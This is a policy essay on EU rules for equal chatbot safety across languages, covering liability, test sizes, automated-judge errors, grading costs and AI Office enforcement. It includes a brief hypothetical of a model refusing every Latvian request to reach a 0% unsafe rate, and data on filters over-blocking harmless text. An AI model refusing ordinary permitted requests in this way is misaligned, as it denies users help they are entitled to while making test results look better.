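Under a liability approach, courts would do the checking. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software. Injured people do not have to prove negligence, but they must generally show that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused their injury. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination alone is not enough. A Latvian speaker might therefore have a claim if they took a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice, but not if they merely received worse answers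 than an English speaker.

A company could try to lower people's expectations by labelling its Latvian support "experimental". It could also count on delay. The Rohingya plaintiffs in California missed a filing deadline, and the petitioners in Nairobi have waited almost four years for a trial. Some European lawmakers want stronger liability for AI in general. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the German MEP Axel Voss accused the Commission of neglecting the subject and that other MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to address gaps in the AI Act.

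Liability would work better alongside publication, because a published failure rate in Latvian would help a plaintiff show that the company knew about the problem. Liability alone might give companies a reason not to test at all.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the chatbot really gives unsafe answers to 2% of risky requests in English and 4% in Latvian. A test with 100 answers per language would find about two unsafe answers in English and four in Latvian, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

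Researchers usually design a test to meet two conditions. If there is no real gap, the test should report one no more than 5% of the time (5% significance). If there is a real gap of the expected size, the test should find it at least 80% of the time (80% power). For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed per language is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

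The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% conditions. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 graded answers per language, or about 27,000 for the EU's 24 official languages, to test for one kind of harm. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, smaller gaps take many more answers to detect. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800 answers per language.

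If a regulator compared 23 languages with English, about one would fail by chance even if all 24 were equally safe. A stricter threshold could avoid this, but the test would need to be roughly twice as large.

| Question | Answers per language | Answers for 24 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Is the unsafe rate below a floor of 4%, if it is really 2%? | about 480 | about 11,500 |
| Is a 4% rate in one language worse than 2% in English? | about 1,140 | about 27,000 |
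| The same comparison for 23 languages, with a stricter threshold | about 2,200 | about 53,000 |

Testing against the floor takes fewer answers than testing for equality, because the floor's limit is a fixed number, while an equality test also requires estimating the English rate. With 480 answers, the regulator could pass a product if 12 or fewer were unsafe. A product with a true unsafe rate of 4% would pass about one time in twenty, and one with a true rate of 2% about five times in six.

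Ranking languages from best to worst is even more misleading. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system whose true error rate was exactly 10% in each of ten languages. The gap between the best and worst languages averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. A newspaper could publish a ranking based on such results even though the system was equally reliable in every language.

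To test whether a gap between languages could be due to chance, the researchers suggest pooling all the results, reassigning them to languages at random many times, and measuring the gap each time. They tried this on Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open filter from Alibaba. The share of subtly hateful posts it missed differed by 68.6 points between the best and worst languages, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, so the gap was almost certainly real. The share of harmless posts it flagged differed by 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 expected by chance, so that gap is not evidence of unequal treatment.

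A rule also needs to specify the variety of the questions as well as their number. In the test of hateful posts, each language had about 140 examples built from about 20 sentence patterns, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would have been with unrelated examples. A company could meet a requirement for 1,140 Latvian answers by asking 20 questions in 57 wordings each, and the result would be much less reliable than it looked.

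### How a judge can invent a gap

Few companies would pay people to grade every answer, so most would use an automated judge. The earlier Japanese results showed how a judge can hide a safety gap between languages by missing unsafe answers. It can also make a gap appear where none exists by flagging safe answers.

Suppose the chatbot's true unsafe rate is 2% in both English and Latvian, and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers in both. It wrongly flags 1% of safe answers in English and 3% in Latvian, perhaps because it misreads some Latvian idioms. Out of 10,000 answers in each language, the results would be:

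| | English | Latvian |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe answers the judge flags | 180 | 180 |
| Safe answers the judge flags by mistake | 98 | 294 |
| All flagged answers | 278 | 474 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 2.8% | 4.7% |

The chatbot appears much less safe in Latvian than in English, although it is equally safe in both. Because 98% of the answers are safe, even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. With 1,140 answers per language, a regulator would find this imaginary gap statistically significant about two-thirds of the time.

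A company that knew the judge's error rates could correct the result. It would subtract the false alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. For Latvian, that is (4.7 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or about 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the company thought the false alarm rate was 2% instead of 3%, it would get an unsafe rate of about 3.1%. People would have to grade about 770 safe answers in each language to reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 1% from one of 3%.

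Having native speakers check only the answers the judge flags costs less. In a test with 1,140 answers per language, the judge would flag about 32 in English and 54 in Latvian. The checkers would find about 21 unsafe answers in each language, so the gap between the two languages would disappear after fewer than 90 checks.

This remedy does not catch unsafe answers that the judge passes. If the judge missed half of the unsafe Latvian answers, about 1% of all answers would be unsafe and unflagged. A random sample of 300 answers that the judge had passed would contain about three of them, enough to suggest a problem but too few to measure it well. A regulator should therefore ask for human checks of both the flagged answers and a sample of the rest.

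### Costs and scarce experts

The cost of an equality test depends mostly on how long people take to grade an answer. Suppose two people spend three minutes each on every answer, at €40 an hour. Each answer then costs €4 to grade. A test in 24 languages would cost about €109,000 for one kind of harm and about €550,000 for five. Writing the questions and repeating the test for each new model would add to this, and specialists in medicine or weapons would charge much more than €40 an hour. But even several times this amount would be a small expense for OpenAI or Google.

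The cost could be a serious burden for a start-up. On the same assumptions, a company that offered a chatbot in Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian would pay about €6,000 to test a floor for one kind of harm, or about €29,000 for five. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by making the developer of the underlying model publish its own results, so that the start-up would only have to test what it had changed. They could also provide shared test questions.

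The EU already accepts lighter duties for small companies in principle. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with severe risks, gives small and medium-sized companies simplified ways to comply. Exempting small companies completely from a parity rule would still be risky, because a companion app with 20,000 lonely users may do more harm than a shopping assistant with a million. A small company could reasonably test for fewer kinds of harm, as long as it tested for the ones its users were most likely to face.

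The shortage of qualified graders is most serious for weapons and hacking, where graders need technical knowledge as well as the language. But a trained native speaker can judge whether a chatbot responded sensibly to a threat or a mention of suicide. On the same assumptions as before, grading 480 answers twice would take 48 hours. Latvia can supply two trained native speakers, who would finish in about three working days.

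Graders would be harder to find for a small language with few professional linguists, and reading about abuse or suicide all day can be distressing. Companies would also compete for the same few people. A public institute could employ the graders and share the results, although companies might then have to give it access to unreleased models.

### Withdrawal from small languages

Any rule that requires a test in each language makes every additional language more expensive to offer. If a floor test for five kinds of harm costs €9,600 and the company repeats it four times a year, testing in Latvian costs about €38,000 a year, or about 8 cents per user if the product has 500,000 Latvian-speaking users. The same testing for a smaller language with 2,000 users would cost about €19 per user, and the company might prefer to drop the language.

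Companies have delayed or withdrawn products because of regulation. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information, then launched it about a month later in more than 40 languages. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. These cases show that threats to delay or withdraw a product can be genuine, but neither involved the cost of making a particular language safe.

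Companies can also withdraw the protection but keep offering the product, as X did when it dropped its Polish moderators without closing its service in Poland. An argument about withdrawal should therefore consider that, without a rule, speakers of a small language may keep a product that the company has stopped making safe for them.

People may not be better off if a company withdraws its chatbot from their language. Someone who cannot see a doctor may benefit from a chatbot that gives good advice 94% of the time, especially if the alternative is a rumour on social media. A ban on untested languages would deny that person the chatbot. Requiring companies to publish their test results would cause fewer withdrawals, since a company could admit that its results in a language were poor and keep offering it. A minimum safety standard would cause more withdrawals than publication but fewer than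 a ban. Lawmakers could soften it by giving companies a year or two to reach the standard in small languages and requiring a clear warning in the meantime.

Withdrawing a language is also difficult in practice, because a model can answer in languages that nobody chose to support. Lawmakers could base the duty on use instead of what the company offers. For example, a company might have to run a full test in any language used by at least 50,000 people a week, and provide a warning and run a basic test for the most severe harms in the others. Companies can detect the language of most conversations automatically, though they will make mistakes with very short messages, mixed languages and similar languages such as Croatian and Serbian.

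The company could respond by making the model refuse every request in Latvian. The model's unsafe rate in Latvian would then be 0%, but the product would be useless in that language.

### Over-blocking and pressure from governments

A less extreme version of this could happen with an ordinary filter. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small version of Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. They gave it harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, such as replies criticising a hateful post. When they counted only the "unsafe" label, the filter flagged between 40% and 50% of these sentences in ten of eleven languages. When they also counted "controversial", it flagged between 78% and 85%. These sentences were deliberately difficult, so the filter would flag a much smaller share of everyday conversation. But the result shows that a company could easily change one setting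 to catch more harmful text, and that doing so would also flag more harmless text.

A parity rule could limit both over-blocking and missed harm. A limit on over-blocking alone would fail as badly as one on missed harm alone. In the same study, a list of offensive words flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences but also missed all of the hateful ones, because the list used the Hindi script and the test sentences used Latin letters.

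Testing both kinds of error would roughly double the number of answers to grade, but it would reveal problems that adjusting a filter's strictness could not fix. PolyGuard, another open filter, flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic sentences and missed 15.9% of the subtly hateful ones. Adjusting its strictness would reduce one error but increase the other, so its developers would have to improve its understanding of Arabic. Regulators would also need to measure how helpful answers are, since safety training can make them less helpful without making the model refuse.

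A government could abuse a parity rule by classifying criticism as harm. For example, it could define extremism to include calls for regional autonomy. If a platform then removed "extremist" posts less often in a minority language than in the capital's language, the government could demand equal treatment, which would mean more censorship of the minority.

Lawmakers could limit this danger by listing a few specific harms in the law, such as threats of violence and encouragement of suicide, and giving enforcement to a body that ministers cannot direct. Requiring a company to test a product is also less dangerous than ordering it to remove particular posts. Published figures on over-blocking would help journalists notice if a company began refusing political questions in one language. These precautions depend on independent courts and a free press, so they would offer little protection in a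 country that has neither. A rule that only required companies to publish test results would probably be safer there than one that let officials set the pass mark.

### Who would do the checking

If the EU adopted a parity rule, the AI Office would probably enforce it for the largest chatbots. In July 2025, the independent experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI Safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200.

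The safety unit is still less than half that size. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had 36 people in late July 2026. The Commission told the European Parliament before August that the unit had over 40 staff and the whole Office more than 140, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Uuk cites a September *New York Times* count of about 40.

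The Office is growing. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employed 71 people, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts to them during 2027. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, puts the expansion at 38 people and suggests that it was already under way. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, it would have about 80 people.

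The EU AI Office's recruitment is slow partly because candidates must have European citizenship and be willing to live in Brussels, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, although it has no AI law to enforce.

The AI Office could not grade every answer itself. If each answer takes two people three minutes, testing ten products for equal safety in 24 languages, across five kinds of harm, would take about 85 person-years, roughly twice what the safety unit's staff could do in a year. Testing only whether the products meet a minimum level of safety would still take about 36 person-years. The Office can hire outside experts, and the Commission's translators cover all 24 official languages, but most of the translators have no training in suicide prevention or hate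 speech.

Spot checks are more realistic. The companies could test every language, and the Office could repeat the tests in four languages chosen at random each year. Enforcing a floor this way would take about six person-years for the same ten products. If a chatbot fell below the standard in six of the 24 languages, the Office would have a 71% chance of choosing at least one of them. If it fell short only in Latvian, the chance would be 17%. The Office should therefore also respond to complaints and use a large fine to make up for the low risk of getting caught.

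Without some checking of this kind, the Office would have to trust the companies. In November 2026, several civil society groups, MEPs and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the letter, which is about severe risks, not language. A parity rule would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because fewer outsiders can check a claim about Latvian than one about English.

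National authorities would have to enforce a parity rule for many other products, such as recruitment tools from companies that don't develop the underlying model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for AI supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A small country's authority would be the natural place to find people who can read the country's language, but it may also have the smallest budget.

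Enforcing a parity rule against ChatGPT would also require coordination, because the Commission supervises it under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments. Otherwise, one team might examine ChatGPT's answers in Latvian without seeing the developer's test results that the other team held.

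### Reaching companies abroad

Most of the leading chatbots come from the United States and China, but the EU has considerable leverage over companies that want European customers. The AI Act covers foreign providers if they supply the EU market or if organisations in the EU use their systems' output. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for most breaches, and it can order a model off the market.

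On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office expects providers to have appointed a representative, and it asked those with the most capable models further questions about their extra safety duties. It could use a similar request to ask which languages a company had tested and what it had found. This would take little effort, though the answers would still need checking.

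Politics may make the Commission more cautious about punishing a foreign company than the law requires. McNeil notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. A dispute over whether a judge misread Latvian idioms would be a weak basis for another fine. This is a further reason to prefer a simple floor to strict equality.

Fines are less useful when a developer releases a model for anyone to download and does no business in Europe. The regulator may then have to pursue the European company that built a product on the model. That company may be small and unable to retrain the model, but it could add a filter, restrict risky subjects or choose a safer model. Making it responsible would therefore give speakers of less widely spoken languages some protection.

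Countries with less market power, such as Kenya, would struggle to enforce any of the five designs against a company with no local staff. Several African countries acting together would be harder to ignore. They could also share the cost of hiring native speakers as graders for languages spoken in more than one country, such as Swahili, Somali and Oromo.
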